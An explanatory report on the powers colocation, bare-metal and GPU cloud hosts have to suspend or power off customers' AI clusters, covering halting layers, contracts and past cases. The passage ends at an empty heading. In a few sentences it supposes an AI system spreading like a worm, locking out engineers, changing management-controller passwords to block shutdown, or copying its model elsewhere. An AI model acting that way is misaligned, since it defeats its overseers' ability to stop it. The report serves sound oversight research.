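# What hosting companies can switch off: suspension powers of colocation, bare-metal and GPU cloud providers compared with hyperscalers

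## What a host can switch off, and what limits it

A host supplies the building, the machines or the cloud service on which another company, the customer, runs its software. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) in one place, and the up-front cost is so high that AI developers often rent the capacity, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

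A host can stop an AI system that somebody else built and operates. The reason is usually mundane, such as an unpaid bill or a breach of the acceptable use policy, the part of a hosting contract that lists forbidden uses. Heim and colleagues would add uncontrollable behavior by an AI system, such as spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm. Suspension means withdrawing service for a time, and termination means ending the contract. The actions a host takes to stop a system, from disabling an account to opening a circuit breaker, are halting tools. Which of them a host has depends mostly on what it owns.

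### The four hosting models

In colocation, the customer buys its own servers and puts them in somebody else's building. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which governs energy reporting by data centres, a colocation operator manages and sells space, security, network access, power and cooling, while the customers install and manage their own networks, servers and storage. Equinix, a large colocation company, divides these responsibilities the same way, but its staff will install a server or add a cable for an hourly fee at the customer's request.

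In the other three models, the host also owns the servers. A bare-metal host rents each physical server whole to one customer, who controls the operating system. Heim and colleagues note that the customer is responsible for all the software, but the host keeps control of the network.

Hyperscalers are the largest general-purpose clouds, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They mostly rent out virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server that the host's virtualization software keeps separate. AWS's *Shared responsibility model* makes AWS responsible for everything from that software down to the physical security of the building, and the customer responsible for the guest operating system and whatever runs on it.

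Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are cloud companies whose main business is renting GPUs. *It's the People, Not the Placement* (2025) reports that traditional clouds can move a virtual machine from one physical server to another without the customer noticing, but neoclouds cannot move work across platforms this way because their hardware is mixed. A hyperscaler can therefore often move work off a server before switching it off, while a neocloud may have to stop the job.

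| | Colocation | Bare metal | Hyperscale cloud | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Host owns or leases it and controls entry | Host, or a colocation company it rents from | Host, or a landlord it rents from | Host, often as tenant of a colocation company |
| Power | Host, as far as the customer's racks | Host, or its landlord | Host, or its landlord | Host, or its landlord |
| Network | Customer inside its racks; host for the cables and access it sells | Host | Host; customer sets rules on a virtual network | Host; customer sets some rules |
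| Server | Customer owns and controls it | Host owns it; customer controls what runs | Host owns and controls it; customer gets a virtual machine | Host owns it; customer often gets the whole machine |
| Operating system | Customer | Customer | Customer inside the virtual machine, host beneath it | Customer on whole machines; host on managed services |
| Account | Host's portal for orders and entry, with no hold on the servers | Host's portal for ordering, restarting and cancelling servers | Host; the account governs every machine and disk | Host; similar to a hyperscale account |

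The provider categories overlap. Google Cloud also rents out bare-metal servers, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Every leading neocloud named in Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) has a presence in Equinix's data centres, so one company often owns the servers while another controls the circuit breakers.

### A cluster of 1,024 GPUs

Take a customer with 1,024 GPUs, in 128 servers of eight GPUs each, four servers to a rack, which makes 32 racks. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100, a server of exactly this kind, at 10.2 kilowatts at most. That is about 41 kW a rack and 1.3 megawatts for all 128 servers, before cooling, storage and network switches. (The same data sheet also lists a heat output of 38,557 BTU an hour, which converts to 11.3 kW. The two figures do not quite fit together; with the larger one the cluster would draw about 1.4 MW.)

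Newer hardware packs GPUs far more tightly. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, as drawing 120 to 140 kW per rack, based on vendor-stated or widely reported figures. With those racks, 1,024 GPUs would fit into 15 racks and draw roughly 1.7 to 2 MW.

The cluster is small by frontier standards. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked), needs about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At the same rate, the cluster's 1,024 chips would need more than fourteen years, but they are plenty for adapting an existing model or running many copies of one.

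### From the account to the circuit breaker

There are six layers at which somebody could halt this cluster. No host necessarily holds all six.

1. The account. The host suspends it, which locks the customer out and, in a cloud, usually stops every machine under it. Stored data stays on the host's disks, out of the customer's reach, and copies of the software at other hosts keep running. The host can reinstate the account, although the machines may not come back with it.
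2. The single machine. Through its control plane, the software for creating, changing and deleting customers' machines and networks, the host stops one virtual machine or one server. Whatever was in memory disappears; the attached disks survive, and the host can start the machine again. Deletion is another matter, since the disks may go too and then only a backup helps.
3. The network. The host blocks traffic in software, closes a port on a switch, or unplugs a cross-connect, the cable that joins the customer's equipment to a carrier or another customer. Communication stops and the computing itself may carry on. All the data survives, and the host reverses the act by restoring the rule or plugging the cable back in.
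4. The management controller, often shortened to BMC. This is a small computer on the server's board that can switch the server on or off whatever its operating system is doing. All eight GPUs stop and their memory empties, the drives keep their contents, and the same controller can switch the server on again.
5. The rack's power strips. If the host can switch the outlets remotely, it takes down every server and switch in the rack, management controllers included. The drives keep their contents. Turning the outlets on again reverses it, after which the servers still have to start up.
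6. The circuit. The host opens a breaker that feeds one rack or several. Everything on that circuit stops, possibly including another customer's equipment, and again the drives survive. Closing the breaker restores power, though an abrupt cut sometimes corrupts a file or kills a component.

Of the actions on this list, only deletion destroys a model. Each DGX H100 has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a power cut across the example cluster wipes up to 82 terabytes. A training run then loses all progress since its last checkpoint, the last saved copy of the half-trained model. The checkpoint is stored on drives, perhaps in another building or with another host, and anyone who holds it can resume training from it elsewhere.

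The effect of cutting the network depends on the job. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to exchange little data with the outside world, so the run may continue for days after a host blocks the cluster's internet connection. If the host blocks the links between the servers, the run stalls almost at once, because the servers constantly exchange results. If the cluster runs a model that answers users' requests, blocking the internet connection makes the model useless to them, though the GPUs stay on.

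Electrical redundancy, which data centres install so that no single failure stops a customer, also makes a cluster harder to switch off. A DGX H100 has six power supplies of 3.3 kW. According to NVIDIA, if three of them lose power the server keeps working at reduced performance (three supply 9.9 kW, just short of the 10.2 kW maximum), and if fewer than three have power only the management controller is available. If each of a cluster's 32 racks takes two feeds, with three of every server's supplies on each, opening the 32 breakers on one feed only slows the cluster down, and the host has to open all 64 to cut its power. Cutting the building's grid connection doesn't stop the servers either, because batteries and generators take over.

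### Reach, right and knowledge

Any host's power to switch off a customer is limited separately by its technical ability to stop the computing, its contractual right to do so, and its knowledge of what is running.

Heim and colleagues rate withdrawing service from a whole account as technically highly feasible, and they note that hosts already do it widely. In 2024 they judged that a host could not single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. That judgement covers rented machines. A hyperscaler that runs a model itself and sells access to it as a service knows which model it is running. In the example cluster, the host can stop all 128 servers or any one of them, but it cannot pick out the misbehaving model on twenty of them unless the customer says which twenty.

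The contract sets the next limit. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model*, a law firm's guide to colocation agreements, warns that some hosts hold rights to suspend or terminate service because of perceived financial risk. It advises customers to negotiate objective triggers and cure periods, which give a party time to fix a breach before the other may act. The guide does not estimate how common these suspension and termination rights are. A customer with 1.3 MW of expensive hardware at stake wants to restrict the host's power to suspend service as far as possible, and a large customer has the leverage to insist. A host can still physically halt the cluster without a contractual right to do so, but it exposes itself to a lawsuit unless a law or a government order gave it that right.

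Hosts are limited most by how little they know about what their customers run, and colocation hosts know the least. The European Commission's energy rules reflect this. For the first two reporting periods, a colocation operator that could not gather data for two of the required indicators only had to state how much of its floor area its figures covered, and it could collect figures from customers through an anonymous reporting scheme. An operator that has to survey its customers to learn what equipment is in its halls will not spot a dangerous model running there.

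Hosts that own the servers know more. Heim and colleagues, drawing partly on six interviews with commercial hosts, report that billing records show how many GPUs a customer has and for how long, and that the customer can hardly falsify them. Power draw and traffic between servers give some indication of what kind of job is running. Classifiers trained on such data have told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but mostly on jobs the researchers had run themselves, under more controlled conditions than any real data centre offers. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reporting customers to a regulator, and cutting off a paying customer presumably requires at least as much accuracy. On bare metal, the host also has trouble collecting more informative measurements, such as how busy each GPU is.

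Under their terms, hosts generally may not look at customer data unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or the health of the cluster requires it. So a host might know that 128 servers have run at full load for three weeks in a pattern that resembles training, but not what the model was learning to do. The warning will often have to come from the customer, a victim or a government.

### Decision time and execution time

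The time a host takes to stop a customer has two parts. Decision time runs from the alarm to the host's decision to act, and execution time runs from that decision until the computing stops. People who talk about an "off switch" for AI tend to be thinking of execution time.

In May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other developers' applications and kept part of its own systems on Google Cloud. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline, in which monitoring detected the first failures at 22:10 UTC and users could not log in by 22:11. The report dates the suspension itself to 22:20, which cannot be right if the suspension caused those failures. Google's execution time was therefore probably a matter of minutes, but nobody outside Google can measure it without knowing when Google decided to suspend the account.

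It is even harder to establish how long the decision took. Railway says the suspension was a mistake, part of an automated action that hit many accounts, and that Google did not contact customers beforehand. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the story. If Railway is right, software made the decision quickly and wrongly, and Google was able to suspend accounts without knowing enough about them.

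Recovery took much longer. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, nineteen minutes after the first failures, but the machines stayed off and the disks inaccessible. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. Machines began to recover at 01:30, and Railway did not consider the platform stable enough to move to monitoring until 06:14, about eight hours after the first failures. Railway's workloads on its own servers and on AWS kept running throughout, but users could not reach them from 22:35 because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google Cloud. To anyone checking from outside, those workloads would have appeared to be off.

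Warning the customer first would lengthen decision time. An hour's notice would let an honest customer save a checkpoint and lose almost nothing, but it would also let a dishonest one copy the model to another host.

For the example cluster, a host with access to the management controllers could power off all 128 servers in parallel in about a minute. A host that controls only the breakers would have to send someone to open 64 of them, which would take about an hour at a minute each. In either case, if the contract gives the customer ten days to cure the breach and no exception applies, the cluster keeps running for those ten days.

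## Colocation, from the 1990s: power, cables and doors

Colocation grew out of the telephone business. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local phone companies to let competitors install equipment in their exchanges. Companies such as Equinix, founded in 1998, offered internet firms a similar arrangement in buildings that no single carrier controlled. Because the customer owns the servers, the host has to stop the computing from outside the machines, by switching off breakers, unplugging cables, refusing entry or sending its own technicians to the rack.

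### Breakers

Grid electricity passes through batteries, which bridge any interruption, to large power distribution units. These split the supply into smaller circuits, each with its own breaker and each running to one cabinet. Under 11:11 Systems' *Colocation Service Terms* (2023), the host's power cabling stops at the cabinet, and each cabinet gets two circuits from separate distribution units unless the order specifies something else. In its licence form for US state and local government, Equinix offers the same paired circuits as "redundant power".

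Two feeds for each of the 32 racks in the example cluster make at least 64 breakers, and the real number is probably higher. US electrical rules limit the steady draw on a circuit to 80% of its rating, and two other colocation contracts, Cologix's *Master Services Agreement* and Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024), include the same limit. At 80%, a common three-phase circuit of 60 amps carries about 34.5 kW at 415 volts and 17.3 kW at 208 volts. Each rack in the example draws 41 kW. If either feed must be able to carry the rack alone, each feed needs two such circuits at the higher voltage or three at the lower. That makes 128 or 192 breakers in total. At a minute each, one person would need more than three hours to switch off 192 breakers. The number falls back to 64 with larger circuits or if the customer accepts less redundancy.

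The host could save most of that work by opening a breaker further up the chain. Suppose a pair of distribution units can supply ten racks of this size. The cluster fills three pairs and takes two of the ten places on a fourth, and the host has presumably sold the other eight to someone else. Opening the main breakers on all four pairs takes eight operations but also blacks out the neighbour's eight racks. A careful host could leave the neighbour's power on with ten operations, by opening the six main breakers that feed only this customer and the four small ones for the last two racks (assuming one circuit per feed). That works only if the host laid out the racks that neatly and kept good records. It is easy when a customer rents a whole hall, but when a customer rents only four racks, opening any main breaker would also cut someone else's power.

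A host that cuts a neighbouring customer's power by mistake owes that customer little under the contract. Equinix promises customers with redundant power less than 26 seconds of outage per rack per month, and an outage counts only if both circuits fail together. If Equinix breaks that promise, it credits the customer with a day's power charges for the affected racks, plus another day's charges for every further full hour, up to a month's charges. The customer has no other remedy for a missed service level. The host presumably worries more about the damage to its reputation than about the credits.

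The number of racks the host has to stop depends on the job. Most training software can't continue when servers drop out, so cutting power to one rack would probably stall a training run across the other 31. The customer can then restart from the last checkpoint without the missing servers, which may take minutes. In a cluster that answers users' requests, each server (or small group of servers) works independently, so losing one rack wouldn't stall the rest.

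Remotely switchable power strips inside the racks would be quicker to turn off than breakers, but the host may not control them, because a customer who brings its own strips also holds the passwords. Cologix requires customers to get its approval before they install their own remotely controlled strips.

### Cables

A colocated cluster connects to outside networks through cross-connects, which are cables that belong to the host, so the host's technicians can normally unplug them at a panel in a shared room without entering the customer's cage. Even a large cluster may have only a few. Some hosts, including Cologix and Centersquare, also sell the internet connection itself and can block it remotely on their own routers.

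A training run continues after the provider unplugs the customer's cross-connects, because the wiring between the customer's racks belongs to the customer and stays in place. But if a cluster is spread over two cages or two buildings on one campus, its servers communicate through a cross-connect, and unplugging it separates the two halves. A cellular modem hidden in a rack would also keep working. It would be too slow to move a large model quickly but fast enough to send commands.

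A customer who hires another carrier to get around the cut needs a new cross-connect from the same host, which can refuse it and keep the customer disconnected. Carriers acting from outside the building have less control, as the McColo case showed in 2008.

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included the operators of several of the largest botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent most of the world's spam. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, sent evidence of this to the carriers that linked McColo to the internet. On 11 November 2008 two of them, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it. Hurricane Electric told Krebs it had cut McColo off within an hour of looking into the matter. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, although estimates varied.

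The carriers had not touched the servers, however, and McColo had a spare link. On 15 November it came back online for some hours through another carrier, TeliaSonera. Before TeliaSonera cut the connection too, the operators of the Rustock botnet moved control of their network to servers in Russia. An AI developer, or whoever had taken over its cluster, would need much less time to copy out a model. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 13 minutes.

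### Doors and technicians

The host can refuse entry almost instantly by deactivating the customer's badges. This stops no computing by itself, because the customer's engineers mostly work remotely, but it closes gaps in the other measures. If the host unplugs the cross-connects but leaves the doors open, an engineer in the cage with a laptop can still run the cluster, and can copy the model onto a portable drive and walk out with it.

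Hosts mainly lock customers out to collect debts. If a customer doesn't pay, Equinix may bar it from accessing or removing its equipment, which leaves the host holding hardware worth far more than the bill. Courts do not always allow this. Law360's *Host Co. Can't Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025) covers a dispute in Midland, Pennsylvania, where the customer's side claimed that Mawson Hosting had shut it out over a $17,000 interest fee and the customer's plans to move elsewhere. In March 2025 a Delaware judge temporarily barred Mawson from blocking access to more than 20,000 of the customer's mining machines and from continuing to use them itself.

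The host's technicians can do any physical work at a rack. Equinix calls this service Smart Hands and limits it to inspecting and handling hardware, with no access to data. Cologix calls it Remote Hands and lists restarting or power-cycling the customer's equipment as typical work. Both companies provide the service at the customer's request.

The technicians are therefore most useful when the customer wants the cluster stopped but can't stop it, for example because an intruder or the AI system itself has locked the customer's engineers out by changing the passwords. The customer can phone the host and give permission, which solves the contractual problem. The technician then holds down 128 power buttons or, if the buttons don't work, pulls 768 power cords, six from each server. Switching off the breakers is faster. If the technician unplugs the wrong machine, the government form caps Equinix's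 liability at the fee for that visit.

Physical tools are also imprecise, and the people who use them don't always know which machine they want. On 21 June 2011 FBI agents raided a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, kept servers that it rented out. The agents took three enclosures full of equipment. In an email quoted by The New York Times, DigitalOne's chief executive complained that the FBI had been interested in one client and had taken the servers of "tens of clients". Several unrelated sites went down, including some of the Curbed Network's blogs. DigitalOne had no staff in the building and heard about the raid from its landlord about three hours after it began.

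A customer with 32 full racks is easier to single out than a website on a shared shelf, but the agents in Reston would still have had trouble picking out one program inside those racks.

### Why the host has no login

The customer sets the passwords on its own servers and their management controllers, and has no reason to give them to the host. The controllers also sit on the customer's own network, so a colocation host lacks the remote power-off that bare-metal hosts have. Equinix states that it doesn't manage or monitor customers' equipment or monitor cross-connects. Its contract with Transport for London has the same wording, on a form that Equinix (2020) drew up four years before its current acceptable use policy.

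The host's lack of access suits both sides. Customers such as banks and governments don't want a host that can read their data, and the host avoids legal duties. Equinix states in its contracts that it is not a "data processor" because it has no access to customer data. Under European privacy law, data processors must protect the data and answer for mishandling it. A host that installed monitoring software to catch dangerous AI would give up that legal position and lose many of its customers.

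Cologix meters every circuit for customers who pay by usage, and measures traffic at its routers about every five minutes for customers who buy variable bandwidth. It also reserves the right to enter a customer's space at any time and for any reason, including to inspect equipment. It could therefore count a customer's GPU servers and track their power draw and traffic, but it could not learn from this what a model was being trained to do.

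### What the contracts allow, and how soon

The Equinix, Centersquare and Cologix contracts give the host very different amounts of freedom. The Equinix column shows the company's form for state and local government, which covers suspension and termination in section 7.

| | Equinix, government form | Centersquare | Cologix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for an unpaid bill | 10 days after notice; no wait if the account is late twice in six months | After the second missed due date in a row | 3 days after notice |
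| Time to cure another material breach before termination | 30 days, and up to 30 more if the customer is working on it | 3 days | 30 days |
| Emergencies | One hour to end a safety threat or an electrical or mechanical interference, or to let Equinix act | No notice for illegality, legal exposure of the host, or imminent harm to its or another customer's network or property | No cure period if, in Cologix's sole opinion, other customers or its operations are at risk |

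Once Equinix contacts the customer, the customer has one hour to stop the problem, offer a plan that Equinix can reasonably accept, or authorize Equinix to fix it. An acceptable plan can give the customer more than an hour to fix the problem. Equinix may take "all reasonable steps", including suspension, only if the customer does none of these three things, and it must promptly lift the suspension once it is reasonably satisfied that the problem is gone. A customer that fails to respond and act within five days, or that has more than three such incidents in a year, can lose the contract.

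The other notice periods last longer than their stated length because of the rules on when a notice counts as received. Under the government form, a formal notice is presumed received five days after mailing or two days after sending by courier. A customer that ignores an invoice has 30 days to pay, then 10 days from receipt of the notice, so the example cluster would run for at least 40 days after the invoice date, or about 45 if Equinix mails the notice. For a breach that doesn't involve money, termination can take 65 days if the customer keeps working on a cure.

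Centersquare's contract oddly allows termination for late payment sooner than suspension. A customer that is more than ten days late is in default, which lets Centersquare terminate the order, but Centersquare may suspend service for non-payment only after a second due date has passed. With monthly invoices, it can terminate roughly 40 days after the first invoice and suspend after roughly 60. Of the three contracts, only this one specifies how the host may suspend service: by denying physical access (including through its own technicians), cutting the connection to outside networks, and cutting the power. The customer goes on paying during the suspension.

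A host is most likely to notice a problem with a GPU cluster when it draws more power than the customer ordered, since the host measures power anyway. Centersquare charges 150% of the normal rate for the excess. Cologix gives customers who pay by the circuit ten days to reduce the draw. After that, it can bill them for another circuit or, if the building has no spare power, end the order on five business days' notice. Under Verizon's *Equinix Colocation Resale* (2024), which covers space that Verizon resells in Equinix's buildings, Verizon may suspend the power after 72 hours. These customers deal with Verizon, although the breakers belong to Equinix.

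Cologix can also suspend a customer immediately for buying cross-connects to resell the connection outside the building. Its standard terms make this a clearer ground for immediate suspension than any harm the customer's software might do to the public.

### Could dangerous software be a "threat to safety"?

Under the government form, it matters a great deal whether a dangerous program starts the one-hour clock or the 30-day one. A program on the example cluster might, for instance, be breaking into a hospital's computers. Section 7 forbids the customer to create "a situation which causes a threat to safety", and gives the risk of fire or another hazard as an example.

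The argument for the short clock relies on the clause's ordinary meaning. An attack on a hospital threatens safety, and the clause doesn't require the people in danger to be inside the data center. Lawyers usually read "including" as introducing examples, so the mention of fire need not exclude other threats.

But the narrow reading looks stronger, because courts also interpret general words in light of the words around them, and the rest of the clause deals with equipment that mechanically or electrically interferes with the building or with other customers. The remedy fits this reading too, since Equinix may do the repair at Smart Hands rates, which are for physical work. It would also be strange for Equinix to disclaim all monitoring of customers' machines and then set a one-hour limit for something it could find only by monitoring them. Courts often construe unclear wording against whoever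 drafted it, which would have helped the customer further, but the form excludes that rule.

A program that endangers the building itself, for instance by tampering with the cooling, falls under the clause on either reading. If the attack on the hospital were real and well documented, Equinix might well cut the power first and argue about section 7 afterwards, since few judges would award much to a customer whose cluster was carrying it out.

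Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) fits software much better. It bans hacking, worms, material that "poses a threat to the public", and anything Equinix judges likely to damage its business or reputation. Equinix may suspend service for violations, with no cure period. But the customer's signed agreement prevails if the two conflict, and a customer with a 30-day cure period would claim a conflict. Equinix would reply that the policy only adds requirements, which the policy does not count as a conflict. It is legally unclear whether a right to suspend is a "requirement". State and local governments have a further defence, because their form binds them to the policies attached to it, and the attachments in the published version are empty placeholders.

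Equinix now sells most of its products under newer terms. According to Equinix's *Universal Terms Framework*, its Universal Terms cover its products globally, and the Data Center Supplemental Terms also apply to colocation orders. TermScout's *Equinix Universal Terms Review & Rating* reports that the Universal Terms let Equinix suspend a customer for payment problems, policy violations or intellectual property infringement, or to prevent material harm. It also reports that customers have between 11 and 30 days to cure a breach before termination. TermScout is a contract-rating company whose certification Equinix advertises, so its praise deserves some skepticism, but its list of clauses is probably accurate.

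"Material harm" would cover the attack on the hospital far more clearly than "threat to safety" does. But TermScout generally leaves product-specific terms out of its ratings, so a colocation customer may have different terms.

Centersquare could suspend service most easily of the three, because an attack on a hospital is illegal and Centersquare may suspend without notice as soon as it becomes aware of a violation of the law. Cologix would have to find a risk to its own operations or to other customers, but it alone decides whether one exists, and it could plausibly cite the prospect of an FBI raid like the one on DigitalOne.

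Suspension is harder to justify if the program hasn't done anything yet. Suppose the cluster is training a model that outside experts consider dangerous, the training breaks no law, and the customer pays its bills. Centersquare's clause on illegality doesn't apply. Cologix could claim an operational risk only with difficulty. Equinix's acceptable use policy fits best because it mentions a "threat to the public" and Equinix's own reputation, but it would have to hold up against the signed agreement.

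A government could remove the uncertainty by ordering the host to act. Equinix's form excuses a failure to perform caused by a law, order or other action of a governing authority. Centersquare's wording also covers a "request" of any government entity. A phone call from an official might be enough to protect Centersquare, but the customer could object that the excuse covers only causes beyond the host's reasonable control, and that a host can decline a request.

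### Whinstone and Rhodium

In its dispute with Rhodium, a bitcoin mining company, Whinstone used its control of both physical access and power against a large customer. Rhodium ran most of its machines at a site in Rockdale, Texas, where Whinstone was its landlord and power supplier. Whinstone is a subsidiary of Riot Platforms, itself one of the larger bitcoin miners. The case is fairly close to AI hosting because a mining site, like a GPU cluster, is a hall of expensive chips that earn money only while they have power.

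On 2 May 2023, Whinstone sued several Rhodium companies for hosting fees that it claimed they owed, and asked the court to confirm that it could terminate their agreements. Rhodium counterclaimed and asked for arbitration. On 27 November, Whinstone's private security guards entered Rhodium's premises and removed its employees to shut down the 125 MW operation, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Texas Bitcoin Mining Operation Shut Down By Host's Armed Security* (2023). The operation's power was close to a hundred times that of the example cluster.

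By Rhodium's account, the guards were armed, and Whinstone locked the premises and cut the power to tens of thousands of computers. Rhodium obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that applies until the court can hold a proper hearing, and then a preliminary injunction to protect its operations while the case continued. It told the court that Whinstone had no valid grounds for treating the contracts as over.

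Despite the injunction, Rhodium defaulted on loans and filed for bankruptcy in August 2024. TheEnergyMag's *Rhodium Sold Temple Bitcoin Mine for $40M; co-CEO Departs* (2024) attributes this partly to Rhodium's worsening relations with Riot. In November the bankruptcy court heard four days of evidence on Rhodium's request to keep its contracts with Whinstone. Rhodium announced a major victory, and in December it said it was about to resume mining at Rockdale.

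In February 2025 Rhodium sued Riot and Whinstone for more than $300 million. It alleged that Riot bought Whinstone, ended a contract for 100 MW and took the power for its own use (Bloomberg Law, *Bankrupt Rhodium Hits Bitcoin Miner Riot With $300 Million Suit*, 2025).

On 17 December 2025, the court approved a plan to wind Rhodium down. Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025) reports that the plan included a $185 million deal in which nearly all of Rhodium's assets went to Whinstone, the company that had cut off Rhodium's power two years earlier.

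Whinstone's motive was commercial, and nobody claimed that Rhodium's machines were dangerous. A judge would probably be slower to order the power back on if the host could show a credible risk to the public, but a colocation host would have difficulty getting evidence of one. If it had none, a customer could argue, as Rhodium did, that the host had cut it off for its own advantage. That argument will become more believable as more AI companies rent space from their competitors.

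## Rented bare metal, from the 2000s: remote power control without a view inside

Renting out whole servers by the month became a large business in the 2000s, with European companies such as Hetzner, OVH (now OVHcloud) and Leaseweb among the biggest sellers. The customer receives the administrator's password for the operating system. The host owns the server, the switch it plugs into and the management controller on its board, so it can power off, disconnect or wipe the machine remotely, but it can't log in to the running system.

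### Forcing a server off

Most servers accept power commands in one of two standard formats. Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell wrote the older one, IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), and Intel (2015) dates its first release to September 1998. DMTF, an industry standards body, maintains the newer one, Redfish, in which the same kinds of commands are sent as ordinary web requests. DMTF's *ComputerSystem.v1_28_0* defines the actions that an administrator can take on a server.

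IPMI and Redfish both distinguish a forced power-off from an orderly one. In IPMI, the hosting company sends a numbered "chassis control" command. Command 0 forces the server off. According to openUBMC's *Chassis Control 命令详情* (2025), part of the documentation for an open-source management controller, this is an emergency measure that gives the operating system no chance to shut down cleanly. The same page explains that command 5 makes the controller imitate a fatal overheating alarm, to which the operating system normally responds by closing its programs and switching off. Lenovo's *POST*, a reference page for its servers, lists the Redfish equivalents as ForceOff and GracefulShutdown.

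An orderly shutdown relies on software that the customer controls. The customer can configure the operating system to ignore the request, or use the warning to save a checkpoint and copy it elsewhere. A host that doesn't trust the customer, or the program running on the customer's machines, therefore has to force the shutdown. With a cooperative customer, it could try an orderly shutdown first, wait five minutes, and force off whatever is still running.

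On the Dell PowerEdge C6100, a forced power-off works like holding down the power button for four seconds, according to Dell's *Chassis control command implementation*. Lenovo advises administrators to wait five seconds after a Redfish request and then check whether the server has changed state. The check matters because an IPMI controller may report a command as complete before acting on it.

In the example cluster, a script can send all 128 power-off commands within a second or two. If the controllers behave like Dell's and Lenovo's, nearly every server is off within ten seconds, and the script can check each one and repeat the commands that failed before a minute is up. A script that handled one server at a time and waited five seconds for each would finish in under eleven minutes. In colocation, one person opening breakers needs about an hour for 64 of them and more than three hours for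 192. The six power supplies in each server slow down a breaker cut but not the controller, which switches off the server's main power whichever feeds are live. The one-minute figure is an estimate, because neither manufacturer's timing comes from a GPU server and bare-metal hosts don't generally publish how long it takes them to power off a whole cluster.

A remote shutdown can fail in two ways. Customers can usually turn their servers on through the host's portal, so if the host forces off 128 servers without also locking the portal, the customer may have them running again a few minutes later. The host may also be locked out of the controller. An administrator on the server can often send commands to the controller through the motherboard, and unless the host has blocked that route, a hostile customer (or an AI system with administrator rights) could change the controller's passwords.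 The host would then have to switch off the outlets in the rack or open the breakers, which is slower but needs no password.

### Disconnecting a server

The host can also leave the server running and cut its network, most directly by disabling the switch port the server plugs into, which has the same effect as unplugging the cable. A GPU server can use many ports. NVIDIA's DGX H100 has eight high-speed connections just for traffic between GPUs, so the example cluster takes up 1,024 ports on that network, besides those for storage and the internet. A script can disable them all. The management controllers stay reachable if the host has put them on a separate network, as it should.

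A host can instead drop the traffic further upstream, on its own routers, which takes fewer steps. Hetzner does this when it "locks" a product, usually a single internet address, though a lock can also cover several addresses, an entire server or a storage box. Customers can confirm a lock with a traceroute, which lists the routers between two machines. The route to a locked server ends at a machine named blocked.hetzner.com. Hetzner also emails the customer an explanation.

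Locking one address may not cut a server off. If the server has a second address, the customer can use that one. If the routers drop only traffic going to the server, it can still send data out. Ordinary file transfers would fail because they need replies, but a program that doesn't wait for replies could keep transmitting. To prevent someone from copying a model out, a host has to drop traffic in both directions on every address. Routers usually apply such a rule within seconds, but Hetzner gives no figure for its own.

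It is often better to disconnect the servers from the network before powering them off. Disconnecting them stops the copying and the damage to outsiders, and preserves what is in memory while the host decides what to do. Forcing the servers off immediately would erase memory, leaving only the disks as evidence of what the program had been doing.

### Isolation from a card the customer can't reach

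A DPU (data processing unit) moves this control into the server itself. It is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. To the server's operating system, it looks like an ordinary network card. When a program on the server sends a packet, the card's processor checks it against a list of rules, then forwards or drops it. The hosting company can edit that list through a separate connection, with its own passwords, without entering the customer's operating system.

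To isolate a server, the host replaces the rules with one that drops all traffic. It can also block traffic more selectively than by disabling a port, for example by cutting off the internet and neighbouring servers but leaving a path open to the one machine an investigator is using. Many hosts attach remote disks through the same card, so the disks appear to the customer's system as local drives. The host can detach these disks, and the customer cannot prevent or undo this from inside the server.

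All this works only if the host has configured the card so that the server's administrator can't change it, and not every card comes that way from the factory. Oracle put its network controls on hardware outside the customer's server when it began renting out bare metal in 2016, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave use DPUs for the same purpose. Older and cheaper dedicated servers mostly have ordinary network cards, so their hosts have to rely on the switch.

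A training run can keep going for a time under this kind of isolation, as it can without an internet connection. In many clusters, the DPU handles storage and outside connections while ordinary network cards carry traffic between GPUs, so the run continues until it needs to load more training data from remote storage or save a checkpoint there.

### Rescue images and reinstallation

Dedicated-server hosts commonly offer a rescue system for customers who have locked themselves out. The host's control plane sets the server to start from the network instead of its own drives, then restarts it, and a small Linux system loads into memory. The customer's drives are not changed, but the software on them does not run.

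A host can use the same mechanism against a customer, stopping the customer's software and logging in to the machine to read any drive the customer hasn't encrypted. This comes close to giving the host the view inside that bare-metal providers normally lack. The main obstacles are contracts, privacy law and the restart itself, which wipes the running program from memory. This method is slower than a forced power-off because a large GPU server takes several minutes to start.

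Reinstalling goes further by writing a new operating system over the old one, and most hosts also erase the drives before renting the server to someone else. A host that acts because it suspects something dangerous should erase the drives last, because erasing destroys the evidence along with the model.

### What stays out of reach

The host can't list the programs on a running server or stop just one of them. If a customer runs a chatbot, a payroll system and a misbehaving agent on one machine, the host can stop the agent only by stopping all three.

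Disk encryption also keeps the host from reading the drives. The server holds the key in memory while it runs, and the customer either types it in at startup or keeps it on a machine elsewhere. A forced power-off clears the memory, including the key. After that, neither the host nor any investigator it gives the drives to can read them unless the customer provides the key. This is another reason to disconnect a server from the network before cutting its power.

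Copies at other companies also survive, so a customer that stores its checkpoints in a second cloud loses only a few hours of training, plus the time needed to find another 1,024 GPUs.

### Notice periods at Hetzner, OVHcloud and Oracle

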